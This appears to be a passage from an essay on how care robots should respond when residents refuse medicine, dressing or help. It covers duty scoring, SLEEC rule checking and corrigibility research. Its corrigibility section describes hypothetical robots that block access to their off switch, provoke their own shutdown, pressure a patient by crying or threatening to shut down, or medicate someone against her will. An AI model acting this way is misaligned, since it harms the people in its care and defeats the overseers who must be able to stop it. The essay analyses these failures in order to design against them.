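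People who are asked to imagine a refusal also miss much of what shapes a real one. Frau Hermann liked her robotic seal until the patients in the next beds shook their heads, and a focus group discussing an invented patient would probably not have predicted that. Someone who tells a focus group that three reminders are reasonable may feel differently when the third comes during the evening news.

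Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment, though the robot was still imaginary. In *Ethics 4.0*, they gave 524 adults, mostly Brazilian or Portuguese, one of eight versions of a story in which a patient refuses medicine. The carer was a human or a robot, stressed either the benefits of taking the medicine or the harm of refusing it, and then either respected the refusal or did not. Participants found it more morally acceptable to respect the refusal, and they thought a carer who did so was warmer but less competent and less trustworthy.

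This result is awkward for anyone designing a robot that accepts refusals. People in the Swiss home repeatedly linked trust in the robot to its competence, so a manager choosing between two robots might prefer the more insistent one even while believing that residents should decide. However, the participants' average age was 39, and only 11.5% had ever needed such care themselves. People who depend on a carer every day may have more reason to trust one who stops when they ask.

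In six earlier studies by Laakasuo and colleagues, summarised by Soares and colleagues, people found it equally acceptable for a robot or a human to respect a patient's refusal, but they judged the robot more harshly than the human for medicating the patient by force. Soares and colleagues did not include a carer who used force in their own research.

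## Programming a robot's answer to "no"

The South Korean staff who judged Mr K's case were divided on whether a robot should stop reminding him to take his medicine. A programmer still has to decide what the robot will do when he says no.

Two research groups have worked out how to make that choice in enough detail to run on a robot. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, score each of the robot's possible actions against a list of duties. Software then learns from ethicists' judgements which duty should prevail. Researchers at the University of York and partner institutions write rules in the form "when X then Y unless Z" and use software to find rules that clash.

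### Giving each action a score

The Andersons start from *prima facie* duties, obligations that hold unless a stronger one overrides them. According to UConn Today, the University of Connecticut's news site, their robot has to weigh the benefit of a medicine, the harm of missing it and the patient's right to decide.

*ETHEL* (Anderson and Anderson, 2008) describes an ethical eldercare system. The Andersons later gave Nao, a small humanoid robot that can grasp a pill bottle, a principle for deciding how often to remind a patient and when to notify an overseer, such as a doctor. In *Scientific American*, they called this a first demonstration of a robot that could make ethical decisions of this kind.

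Anderson and Anderson built a later version with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, their paper with Berenz, lists six actions this robot can take and scores each on seven duties. A positive score means the action satisfies the duty, a negative score means it violates the duty, and a score further from 0 means a stronger effect. The paper's example appears to show the moment when a dose is due. The table leaves out two duties on which every action scores 0.

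| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind the patient | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Charge its battery | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify an overseer | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

In this example the robot reminds the patient. Reminding, charging and looking for a task each have a total score of −1, so the robot could not have chosen by adding up the scores. It needs a principle for weighing one duty against another, and here that principle must rank keeping a commitment above having a full battery.

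The scores already contain moral judgements. They imply that a reminder doesn't reduce the patient's autonomy, a warning reduces it somewhat, and notifying an overseer reduces it most. If the tenth reminder still scores 0, the robot has no autonomy-based reason to stop. The list of actions also doesn't include accepting a refusal, so the robot can accept one only by going off to do something else.

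### Learning the principle from ethicists

In *Towards a principle-based healthcare agent*, the Andersons describe an automated dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist helps to identify which features of an action matter, how strongly each can matter, and whether the robot has a duty to maximise or minimise it. The ethicist also judges which of two actions is right in particular cases. The software then uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that turns examples into readable rules.

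Suppose Mrs Lind, who skips her diuretic before a long bus ride, refuses the tablet at eight in the morning. A doctor has told the robot that missing it does no harm before noon, some harm from noon and serious harm from eight in the evening. The autonomy scores below are the published ones, but the harm scores are invented because the published example involves no harm.

| | Leave her alone | Remind her again | Notify a nurse | Robot's choice |
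|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score at 08:00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Leave her alone |
| Harm score at 12:00 | −1 | 0 | +1 | Remind her |
| Harm score at 20:00 | −2 | −1 | +2 | Notify a nurse |
| Autonomy score all day | 0 | 0 | −2 | |

Suppose ethicists have judged two of these cases and want the robot to remind her at noon and notify a nurse in the evening. The software subtracts the scores for reminding from the scores for notifying. On harm, notifying is ahead by 1 point at noon and by 3 points in the evening. On autonomy, it is behind by 2 points both times.

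The software begins with a rule that is far too general, such as "always notify". This gets the noon case wrong, so the software adds conditions until the rule fits:

notify rather than remind if Δharm ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2

Here Δ is the score for notifying minus the score for reminding. If this rule missed a case that the ethicists judged later, the software would add another set of conditions, joined by "or", until the principle agreed with their judgment of every case. A similar rule, with a minimum harm difference of 1, makes the robot remind Mrs Lind as soon as missing the tablet would do some harm, and otherwise leave her alone.

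This would suit her rather well. She catches her bus, hears a reminder at noon, when she may be willing to take the tablet, and gets a call from a nurse only if she is still refusing in the evening. But the robot has no information about the bus. It records her refusal, and its next steps depend only on the time and the doctor's estimate of harm.

### Whose judgement the robot learns

A minimum harm difference of 2 would have fitted both of the ethicists' verdicts as well as 3. Nobody has judged a case in which the difference is exactly 2, so whether a nurse is told about that patient depends on how the software chooses between rules that fit the verdicts equally well.

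MedEthEx, the Andersons' earlier program for a medical dilemma, needed only four training cases to produce a principle covering all 18 possible cases. With so few, a reader can inspect everything the program learned from, but a single odd verdict among the four could change the answer in several cases that no ethicist considered.

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, say the principles should come from a consensus of ethicists. They expect ethicists to agree because people agree more readily about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat each other. They would use only cases on which the ethicists agree, and they argue that the resulting principle can also justify what the robot does.

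The focus groups' broad agreement about Marie's water partly supports the Andersons. But the Korean caregivers and medical staff disagreed about filming Mr A, which is also a question about how a machine should treat someone. A robot will still encounter cases like his even if the Andersons' method leaves them out because the ethicists disagree. A consensus of ethicists also doesn't include Mrs Lind, who has to live with the reminders.

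### Writing the exceptions by hand

The York group calls its rules SLEEC rules, for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) explains how to write them. Developers choose a principle, such as autonomy, and a practical proxy for it, such as whether the user assents. They match this proxy to something the robot can do, such as recognise speech, and write a simple rule. Then they ask users, carers, lawyers and others when that rule would be wrong, and add an "unless" clause to it for each good answer.

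The main example is a robot that helps people dress. It opens the curtains when the user asks. If she is undressed, it leaves them closed and explains why, but it opens them anyway if she is highly distressed.

This last exception is uncomfortable, although it came from a sensible discussion. Under it, a woman in great distress gets her curtains open, while one who calmly insists on opening them herself gets only an explanation. Rules that respond mainly to visible distress would serve someone like Mrs Adams badly, because she may sit still and look at the wall when she is unhappy.

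Townsend and colleagues recognise that when a person refuses medicine or dressing, respecting their autonomy can conflict with preventing harm. They would count a lack of assent as a reason for the robot not to go ahead with dressing, but accept that another principle may matter more if the situation changes. They do not expect a machine to resolve such conflicts, and think people may have to live with some of them.

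### A fall, a refusal and a fire

*Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Getir Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) gives the same dressing robot a rule for falls: "when UserFallen then SupportCalled unless not assentToSupportCalls". The robot must call support after a fall unless the user does not agree.

If the user says no, the rule no longer requires the robot to call support, but it doesn't forbid the call either. In the SLEEC language, an "unless" with no instruction after it only cancels the robot's duty.

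Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, use a stricter version. Their example is ALMI, a project that prototyped a home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments and chose its tasks with users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. If the robot finds someone on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes. If the person does not assent, it must not call during those four minutes. (The paper's text gives this period as three minutes, but the rule itself specifies four.) A separate rule requires the robot to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm.

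Suppose a woman falls at noon and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The robot cannot obey both of its rules, because it must call by 12:03 due to the smoke but may not call before 12:04 due to the refusal.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban from four minutes to one, which always leaves time to call about a fire. But the shorter ban also gives less protection to everyone who refuses help after a fall when there is no fire. From 12:01 the rule no longer protects the woman's decision, even if she is sitting up and telling the robot to leave her alone. An exception for smoke would have solved the problem without shortening the ban.

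A lasting refusal is hard to write in the SLEEC language. Getir Yaman and colleagues require a time limit on every ban, so that no rule can permanently disable one of the robot's actions. This is a sensible precaution against forgotten bans, but a developer who wants to respect a settled decision, such as "never call my daughter-in-law", has to write further rules to renew the ban.

Time limits are a problem for re-approach too. If the user abandons dressing, the York robot has two minutes to get her agreement to try again, and after that it must call support unless she does not assent. Mrs Adams might need most of those two minutes to let go of the sleeve. Care staff often leave a person alone for much longer before trying again.

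### How software finds the clash

The checking program turns each rule into a description of every sequence of events the rule allows. It marks each tick of the clock with an event called "tock". Then it runs two rules together and searches for a point where nothing more can happen, or where only time can pass.

Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues (2023), in *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents*, give an example of two conflicting rules about curtains. One requires the robot to open them within three seconds of a request, and the other forbids it to open them while the user is undressed. The program reports the sequence that leads to the conflict: a request, an undressed user, then three "tocks" (units of time). At that point, the first rule requires the curtains to be open before any more time passes, but the second still forbids the robot to open them.

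The program also checks for redundant rules. If one rule requires the robot to finish dressing someone and another requires it to finish within two minutes, the first is redundant because a robot that obeys the second also obeys the first. The dressing robot's original nine rules contained four conflicting pairs and two redundant pairs. The 27 checks took less than 30 seconds on a laptop.

Checking rules in pairs cannot reveal a rule that is bad on its own. The ALMI fall rule had this kind of fault because it required the person's assent before the robot could call for help, which an unconscious person cannot give. A second program finds such faults by checking the whole set of rules against a list of things the robot must still be able to do, such as calling for help when someone doesn't respond. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) gave this program a better interface in *LEGOS-SLEEC*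 and tried it with four people from different disciplines.

Calinescu and colleagues fixed the rule so that the ban applies only if the person does not assent *and* is responsive. The robot must therefore also be able to ask something like "Are you okay?" and recognise whether the person answers.

However, as the paper later describes it, the working software blocks the call unless she assents or a more urgent rule applies, such as the one for smoke. Taken literally, that would again leave the unconscious person without help. The wording is probably a slip, but a programmer who followed it could reintroduce the fault that the checker had removed.

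A third kind of check compares the rules with the robot's design. In one ALMI design, the engineers let the robot finish its current task before it dealt with an emergency. The checker found a sequence in which the robot was fetching ingredients for a meal when a woman fell. She agreed to a call, but five minutes passed before the robot made it.

These checks depend on what people tell the software to look for. If the rules made the robot call an ambulance after every fall, whatever anyone said, they would contain no conflict. The software would report a problem only if someone had listed "must be able to leave a person alone when she refuses" as a requirement.

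The people who would notice that omission may be carers or lawyers who cannot read the checker's formal output. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language model to explain the checker's results in ordinary words. This should help if somebody also checks the explanations.

### Can a sensor tell whether she is able to refuse?

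Suppose Mrs Adams falls, and when the robot asks whether she is okay, she answers, "Go away." She is responsive and has not assented, so under the repaired rule the robot may not call for help for a minute. The rule applies in the same way to a healthy woman who has tripped over a rug and wants to get up in her own time.

A microphone can pick up only one of the abilities in the English test of capacity, the ability to communicate a decision. It cannot detect whether Mrs Adams realises that she may have broken her hip. The developers could add a condition called "hasCapacity", but a person would have to set it separately for each decision.

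The Andersons' later robot also has no input for whether the patient understood what she was refusing, though its ten inputs include "refused medication" and "ignored warning". It therefore treats a confused refusal the same as an informed one unless somebody adjusts the scores for that patient.

Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that working out what a user intends takes a great deal of computing power, and that consent may last for days or weeks while a robot's sensors update many times a second. They say developers should cancel a robot if they cannot give it the abilities its rules require. This is good advice from researchers, but a company that has already spent money on the robot will be tempted to settle for a weaker rule.

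It would be better for the robot to use its sensors to detect when a person's capacity is in doubt, then contact somebody who can judge it. After a fall, the robot could open a voice call to a carer Mrs Adams knows, who could ask her where it hurts.

### Mrs Lind's tablet as a SLEEC rule

The York researchers have not published a rule for Mrs Lind's situation, but a developer could write one in their style:

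- when MedicineRefused then RemindAgain within 4 hours
- unless missedDoseHarmful then NotifyNurse within 10 minutes
- unless nurseHasReviewed then not NotifyNurse within 24 hours

If an older woman refuses her tablet at eight in the morning, missing it does no harm, so the robot reminds her by noon. If she refuses again in the evening, when missing it would do serious harm, the robot notifies the nurse. If the nurse has already talked to her and accepted her decision, the robot doesn't notify the nurse for a day.

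The two designs can respond almost identically to this refusal, but they differ in what it takes to change the robot's behaviour. Mrs Lind could read the rule above and ask for a line about bus rides. With the Andersons' robot, she would need someone to change a score or add a training case, then check that the new principle had not changed the answer for other patients. However, the Andersons' design handles degrees of harm better, because a score can rise gradually through the day, whereas the rule requires somebody to decide whether swollen ankles make "missedDoseHarmful" true.

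The order of the exceptions matters as much as their content because, in the York language, the last exception that applies takes precedence. If a developer swapped the second and third lines, the robot would notify the nurse after every harmful refusal, even if she had dealt with the same refusal an hour earlier. The order therefore determines whether harm outranks the patient's decision, which someone skimming the list could easily miss.

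Researchers at the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy, who also work with SLEEC rules, interpret such a list differently. The software in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) checks the exceptions from the top and stops at the first one that is false. It follows a logical reading that Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues developed in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023).

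Suppose Mrs Lind refuses a vitamin she can safely miss, and the nurse has already accepted her refusal. Under the York reading, the last exception applies, so the robot has no duty to remind her again. Under the Italian reading, the software stops at "missedDoseHarmful" because that condition is false, and the robot reminds her. Both programs would be following the same three lines correctly, so a care home that buys rules written for one system would need to retest them before using them on another.

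### Is telling a nurse already an override?

When a robot notifies a nurse that Mrs Lind has refused her tablet, it escalates her refusal but doesn't override it, because nobody has yet made her take the tablet. But the Andersons score this at −2, the most serious violation of autonomy on their list. That score seems about right if the nurse is likely to come and insist, but too harsh if the nurse will ask one question and accept the answer.

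Neither design includes what the nurse does next, so a fixed score has to cover both a nurse who insists and one who listens. The York fall rule instead requires the user's assent before a call is made. This gives the user more control, but it would be a poor rule for a missed heart tablet if the user could not understand the danger. The trade site AZoRobotics describes the Andersons' robot as balancing the risks of a missed dose against respect for the patient's autonomy. That approach allows for both situations if someone has estimated the harm properly.

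Some responses to a refusal should be ruled out whatever their expected benefit. In *Robot Assistance in Medication Management Tasks*, Wilson imagines Patty, who is distressed and doesn't want her medicine, and her robot, SAM. If Patty has become attached to SAM, it could cry or threaten to shut down until she gives in. Wilson would prohibit this outright, and points out that giving her the medicine while she resists could be battery. SAM would then choose among the permitted actions by their expected value, adjusted for empathy. Wilson thinks listening to Patty's worries may work better than arguing, even if the dose is late, because she may trust SAM more afterwards.

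Much of this protection comes from the short list of actions available to the Andersons' robot. It can warn Patty or call somebody, but it cannot hold her down, whatever the scores are. That protection would disappear if a manufacturer put the same software in a robot with strong arms and added "administer medicine" to the list.

### Enforcing the rules on a working robot

De Sanctis and colleagues extended the use of SLEEC rules in 2026 by enforcing them while a robot runs. Their software monitors the conditions in the rules, determines which response they require, and sends it to the robot ahead of the robot's planned actions. They wrote nine rules for a robot that helps people with diabetes exercise and keep to a diet in a rehabilitation centre.

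One rule covers what the robot does when a patient stops exercising. Normally it waits a minute, then shows the next exercise. If she has done fewer repetitions than expected, it encourages her. If it has already encouraged her, it asks her on a screen what she would like to do next, such as rest or stop. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

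Encouraging a patient once and then asking what she wants is a decent response to a refusal. But the robot checks for physical problems only after encouraging her, so if she stops because her shoulder hurts, it will first tell her she should keep going. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and say the robot's ordinary software should handle severe problems.

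The mealtime rules give the patient even less scope to refuse. If she wants food outside her diet, the robot explains why she should keep to it and serves the prescribed meal. She can get a different approved dish if her exercise results allow it or if she is particularly distressed. None of the rules covers a calm patient who doesn't want any lunch.

In 750 simulated tests, the software always selected the response its rules required, taking about 0.08 seconds on average. This is strong evidence that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules are good. The tests also don't show whether a robot can recognise distress or pain, because the researchers fed the conditions directly into the software. They also demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, but that prototype could not yet handle time limits such as the one-minute rest.

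Four academic computing researchers, all of whom had published on SLEEC, reviewed the rules. They improved them, for instance by adding a rule that the robot encourages a patient who complains of being tired, unless she has said she prefers to exercise in silence. A physiotherapist or a tired patient might have suggested that the robot let her rest instead.

De Sanctis and colleagues answer this sort of criticism by saying that their design lets people change the rules without rebuilding the robot and adapt them to individual users. They suggest that a later version could let the user negotiate the robot's response. This would be the most valuable improvement for handling refusals, because the robot could then ask Mrs Lind when she would like her tablet.

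In another extension, *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) expresses SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. This could bring the rules closer to the Andersons' scores. A developer could treat "distressed" or "harmful" as a matter of degree, though somebody would still have to decide how much distress is enough.

### Trying it with people who say no

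Almost all the evidence for both designs comes from software tests and demonstrations. Anderson and colleagues ran their eldercare robot in simulation and on a real machine, and the ALMI team filmed its robot responding to a simulated fall. These tests show that the designs can work on a robot, but not how a resident reacts when the robot reminds her again, or whether she learns that "no" brings a nurse and starts saying "yes" and hiding her pills.

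In *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, Respess, Blalock and Lobaton report a pilot in which 11 older adults and 9 family care partners met Sava, a humanoid Pepper robot trained for conversation and emotional support. Many participants worried about patronising or infantilising language. The researchers propose another method for making moral decisions, which weighs the person's character, the action and its consequences, but the pilot did not test how the robot should answer a refusal.

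A home could first test either program without putting anyone at risk by running it in the background for a few months while nurses worked as usual. Staff would enter each refusal and the harm of missing the dose, and the program would record what it would have done. The residents could then say which answer they would have preferred.

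## Corrigibility when the system's task is to protect someone

The Andersons' design and the York rules both determine how a robot responds to a refusal, but neither specifies who can stop the robot once it has chosen a response. This is a question of corrigibility, and formal models of corrigibility usually include one robot and one human who knows what she wants. These models work poorly when the person has dementia or when the robot also takes orders from other people, and both may be true of a care robot.

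### What makes a system corrigible

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. (Nate Soares is not the Soares who compared human and robot carers in *Ethics 4.0*.) Such a system must:

- tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off;
- not manipulate or deceive them;
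- repair safety measures such as stop buttons when they break, or at least report the fault;
- preserve their ability to correct it, even if it modifies itself or builds other systems.

A robot's goal can conflict with these demands. Suppose a robot scores a point for each dose a resident swallows and expects to deliver three more today. If it scores nothing after somebody switches it off, it can score more by keeping people away from the switch. Its designers could award points for shutting down on command, but if they award five, it can score more by provoking someone into pressing the button. The award must be exactly three points for the robot to have no reason to prefer either outcome. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both failures and knew of no design that met all their requirements.

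Simple machines are easy to switch off. Corrigibility becomes a problem only when a system is capable enough to disable its switch or talk someone out of pressing it. The Evondos dispenser is far less capable than that. Its power switch is hard to reach because the company put it inside a locked compartment. Most of the trouble people have in stopping today's care devices comes from similar decisions by manufacturers.

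Later definitions fit care somewhat better. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. A robot that cries until Patty takes her medicine would fail that test even if its off switch worked. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes the duty to shut down depend on the circumstances, because the right behaviour may vary with them. This suits a lifting robot, which should not go limp while holding someone. Thorstad also drops the usual rule that a system must never bring about its own shutdown, since a system about to do great harm might be right to encourage its shutdown. For example, a robot that detects a resident screaming could ask an assistant to turn it off.

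### The off-switch game

A robot may have a reason to leave its switch alone if it could be wrong about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed this with a game for one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U, which is positive if the action would be good for her and negative if it would be bad. She knows U. The robot's software has only a set of possible values and a probability for each. The robot can do one of three things:

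- act at once, which is worth E[U], the average of the possible values;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that she can allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational human, in the game's sense, allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore produces U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones. That is the larger of the two numbers every time, so on average waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since the larger of U and 0 is never below either of them, the robot cannot lose by waiting:

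E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the software gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose a robot could wheel Mrs Adams into the garden. There is a 0.6 probability that she would enjoy the trip, which gives it a value of 6, and a 0.4 probability that it would frighten her, which gives it a value of −4. Going at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2. If the robot waits for her decision and she decides correctly, she refuses the trips that would frighten her, and the expected value rises to 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. A robot whose only aim is her benefit would then gain 1.6 by letting her refuse.

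Soares and colleagues had already objected that this kind of uncertainty is not enough. They imagined a system told to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. A care robot told to keep residents calm could likewise be unsure which music to play, while its software did not allow for the possibility that calm was the wrong goal.

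### When the robot doubts the person

The result changes if she sometimes decides wrongly. Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U) × U]. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this formula for a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

Here β measures how unreliable her decisions are. At 0 she is always right, and as β grows she comes closer to tossing a coin. For the garden trip, the formula gives these values:

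| β | Chance she allows a good trip | Chance she stops a bad one | Value of waiting | Value of going at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 3.60 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 95% | 88% | 3.24 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 77% | 69% | 2.27 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 65% | 60% | 1.68 | 2.00 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |

At some value between 5 and 10, the robot starts to do better by taking her out to the garden without waiting for an answer. The change comes from the robot's estimate of her judgement, since her chances of enjoying the garden stay the same.

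When the human has dementia, the danger is that a developer who enters the diagnosis as a high β gives the robot a reason to act without the person's agreement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a toddler alone in a self-driving car should not have a big red off switch, but add that this argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Mrs Adams fits neither case, and using a single β for all her decisions would ignore the rule that capacity depends on the decision.

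The mathematics contains a less obvious problem. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

where π′(U) is how steeply her chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and P(correction) is the chance that she reverses the robot's best guess. The gain is small if the robot is nearly certain, because σ² is small. It is also small if she refuses almost everything, because her answer then hardly depends on U and carries little information. So the game gives the least weight to the most persistent refusals. If Mrs Adams refuses her wash nine mornings in a row, a good nurse will change the wash, whereas the robot in the game has grounds for ignoring her.

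The payoffs also don't distinguish between acting with her permission and acting against her wishes. Both score U, so fear, humiliation and the loss of a choice count only if a designer has included them in U.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) changed the off-switch game so that the robot learns what the human wants from her past choices. In 1,000 simulations, they gave the robot 30 slightly unreliable preferences to learn from. A version that kept only its best estimate of her preferences never deferred to her, while versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. They also proved that if the human is imperfect, a robot without uncertainty never does best by deferring.

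Developers should therefore want a care robot's software to record how unsure it is, but not to exaggerate its uncertainty. *The Off-Switch Game* found that a robot made more uncertain than the evidence warrants produces less value for its user, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes such a robot as too inefficient to be useful. For example, a robot that needs a care assistant to approve every sip of water saves the assistant no work.

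### What the robot's model leaves out

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives orders and a robot that may disobey them. It defines the robot's "autonomy advantage" as the extra value the robot achieves compared with following every order. The paper proves that blind obedience is the best policy only if the human's orders are always right. If they are sometimes wrong, a robot with an accurate model can learn from the orders what the human wants and achieve more than it would by always obeying.

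That argument for disobedience depends on the robot's model of what the person cares about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features that mattered to the person from that model. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot obeyed more and still did well.

Software that scored Frau Hermann's mood and loneliness but not her embarrassment would have treated her refusal of the robotic seal as a mistake. Most medicine robots would likewise not account for Mrs Lind's bus ride. Milli and colleagues propose that the robot obey during a trial period (ten orders in their simulation) and calculate how often its own model would have led it to follow a person's first order. If it would often have disobeyed, the model is probably missing something and the robot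 should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

The human may lack information too. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side something the other doesn't know. In its example, a woman wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and her AI assistant knows whether its code is for the old version or the new one. Old code on the new system does little harm, but new code on the old system crashes the computer. Even though she is perfectly rational, the assistant does better by sometimes acting without asking her. The best average result is 1 if it always waits for her decision, but 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code.

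If one side knows everything the other knows, it can safely make the decision. In care, each side usually knows something the other doesn't. A resident knows that her hip hurts, and the robot's records show when she last had a painkiller, so the two need to exchange what they know. Garber and colleagues show that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can decide. Partial communication is less reliable, and in some of their cases it makes the AI defer less. They also assume that asking the human takes no time or effort, which is unrealistic when the human is a nurse on a night shift.

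### One refused tablet in numbers

Suppose a resident refuses a tablet, and the robot can override her, accept the refusal or ask a nurse. The software estimates a probability of 0.7 that her refusal is reasoned, in which case giving her the dose is worth −4. It estimates a probability of 0.3 that she is confused about what the tablet is, in which case the dose is worth 10. These figures are invented.

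- Overriding her is worth 0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × 10 = 0.2.
- Accepting the refusal is worth 0.
- Asking a nurse who can always tell the two apart is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, minus the cost of asking, because she gets the dose only if she is confused.

A real nurse makes mistakes. If he judges both confused and reasoned refusals correctly 90 per cent of the time, recognising confused refusals contributes 0.3 × 0.9 × 10 = 2.7, and mistaking reasoned refusals for confused ones contributes 0.7 × 0.1 × (−4) = −0.28. Asking him is therefore worth 2.42 minus the cost of asking.

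Asking is easily the best choice here unless the nurse is very hard to reach. With the 90 per cent nurse, it beats overriding as long as the penalty for asking is below 2.22. The order of the other two options is much less certain. Overriding beats accepting by only 0.2, and if the probability of a reasoned refusal rises from 0.70 to 0.72, accepting becomes the better option. No sensor can estimate a person's reasons that precisely, so a robot that could not reach a nurse could not rely on this calculation to decide whether to medicate her.

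The next table changes one input at a time. Accepting is worth 0 in every row, and the values for asking do not include the cost of asking.

| Change | Override | Ask a perfect nurse | Ask a 90% nurse | Best choice if asking the 90% nurse costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 3.00 | 2.42 | Ask |
| Refusal is reasoned with probability 0.9 | −2.60 | 1.00 | 0.54 | Accept |
| Tablet is a vitamin, worth 1 if she is confused | −2.50 | 0.30 | −0.01 | Accept |
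| Tablet is a heart drug, worth 40 if she is confused | 9.20 | 12.00 | 10.52 | Override |
| Giving the dose against her will does a further 5 of harm | −4.80 | 1.50 | 0.72 | Accept |

For the vitamin, calling a nurse who is wrong one time in ten isn't worthwhile even if the call itself has no downside, because his mistakes do slightly more harm than the vitamin does good.

The heart drug is more worrying. Asking is worth 10.52 − 2 = 8.52, less than the 9.2 for medicating her against her will, so a robot that follows the arithmetic would override her because the nurse is busy. It would do this even though seven in ten such refusals are reasoned, and even a confused refusal does not give a machine the authority to decide. Designers should leave overriding off the robot's list of actions, as the Andersons did, because otherwise a large enough benefit would make it the highest-ranked action.

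"Right 90 per cent of the time" also doesn't show how accurate a nurse is with each kind of refusal. A nurse who assumes that every refusal is reasoned is right in 70 per cent of these cases, but calling him is pointless because his answer is always the same. Calling a nurse who is right 70 per cent of the time with both kinds of refusal is worth 1.26, before deducting anything for the call. Both nurses would get the same mark in an audit that reported only the share of correct judgements.

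Management partly sets the penalty for asking staff. Benavoli and colleagues found that when communication is penalised, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human. They advise people who value the off switch not to penalise messages. A home that judges its night staff by how few calls they take is penalising messages. Asking also has a drawback if the resident feels that the robot has reported her and resents it.

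The example leaves out two simple options, asking her why she refused and coming back in half an hour if the machine has not locked the dose away by then. Either might distinguish a reasoned refusal from a confused one as well as the nurse would.

### Whose stop button?

All these models have a single human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a second human to future work, and in *Corrigibility* the programmers make the corrections.

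A lifting robot might have its only stop button on the care assistant's handset. It would meet all four requirements for a corrigible system if it halted whenever the assistant pressed the button, reported its faults, deceived nobody at the company that made it and accepted every update. Yet Mrs Adams, lying across its arms, could not stop it. If the assistant were in a hurry, the robot's obedience would make things worse for Mrs Adams, because a clumsier machine might have jammed and stopped the lift.

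One of the stronger recent designs, in Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), has the same gap. It gives a system five separate goals, including deferring to humans, keeping the off switch accessible and telling the truth, and ranks the reward for doing its task last. The ranking is strict, so no amount of success at the task can make up for ignoring a stop command. A stop command would therefore hold even in the case of the heart drug, whereas under the Andersons' learned principle enough harm can outweigh autonomy. But the design protects only the people whose "stop" the designers have counted as a command. If they wire up the nurse's button but treat the resident's push as an obstacle, the ranking gives her push no priority over the task.

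Separating the power to stop a robot from the power to restart it would help. Mrs Adams should be able to stop it by any means she has, such as a word or a push. Only someone who has spoken to her and has authority over that particular decision should be able to restart it. Her daughter could then pause the robot by telephone, but could not tell it to carry on while her mother was pushing it away. Dutch law has a similar asymmetry, since resistance from either the resident or her representative is enough to trigger the step plan.

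Even this rule needs exceptions. A neighbour might stop a robot that Mrs Adams wants, so if anyone else stops it, it should stay stopped only until somebody has asked her what she wants. And the ACCOMPANY groups would not have let Louis turn off his fall alert.

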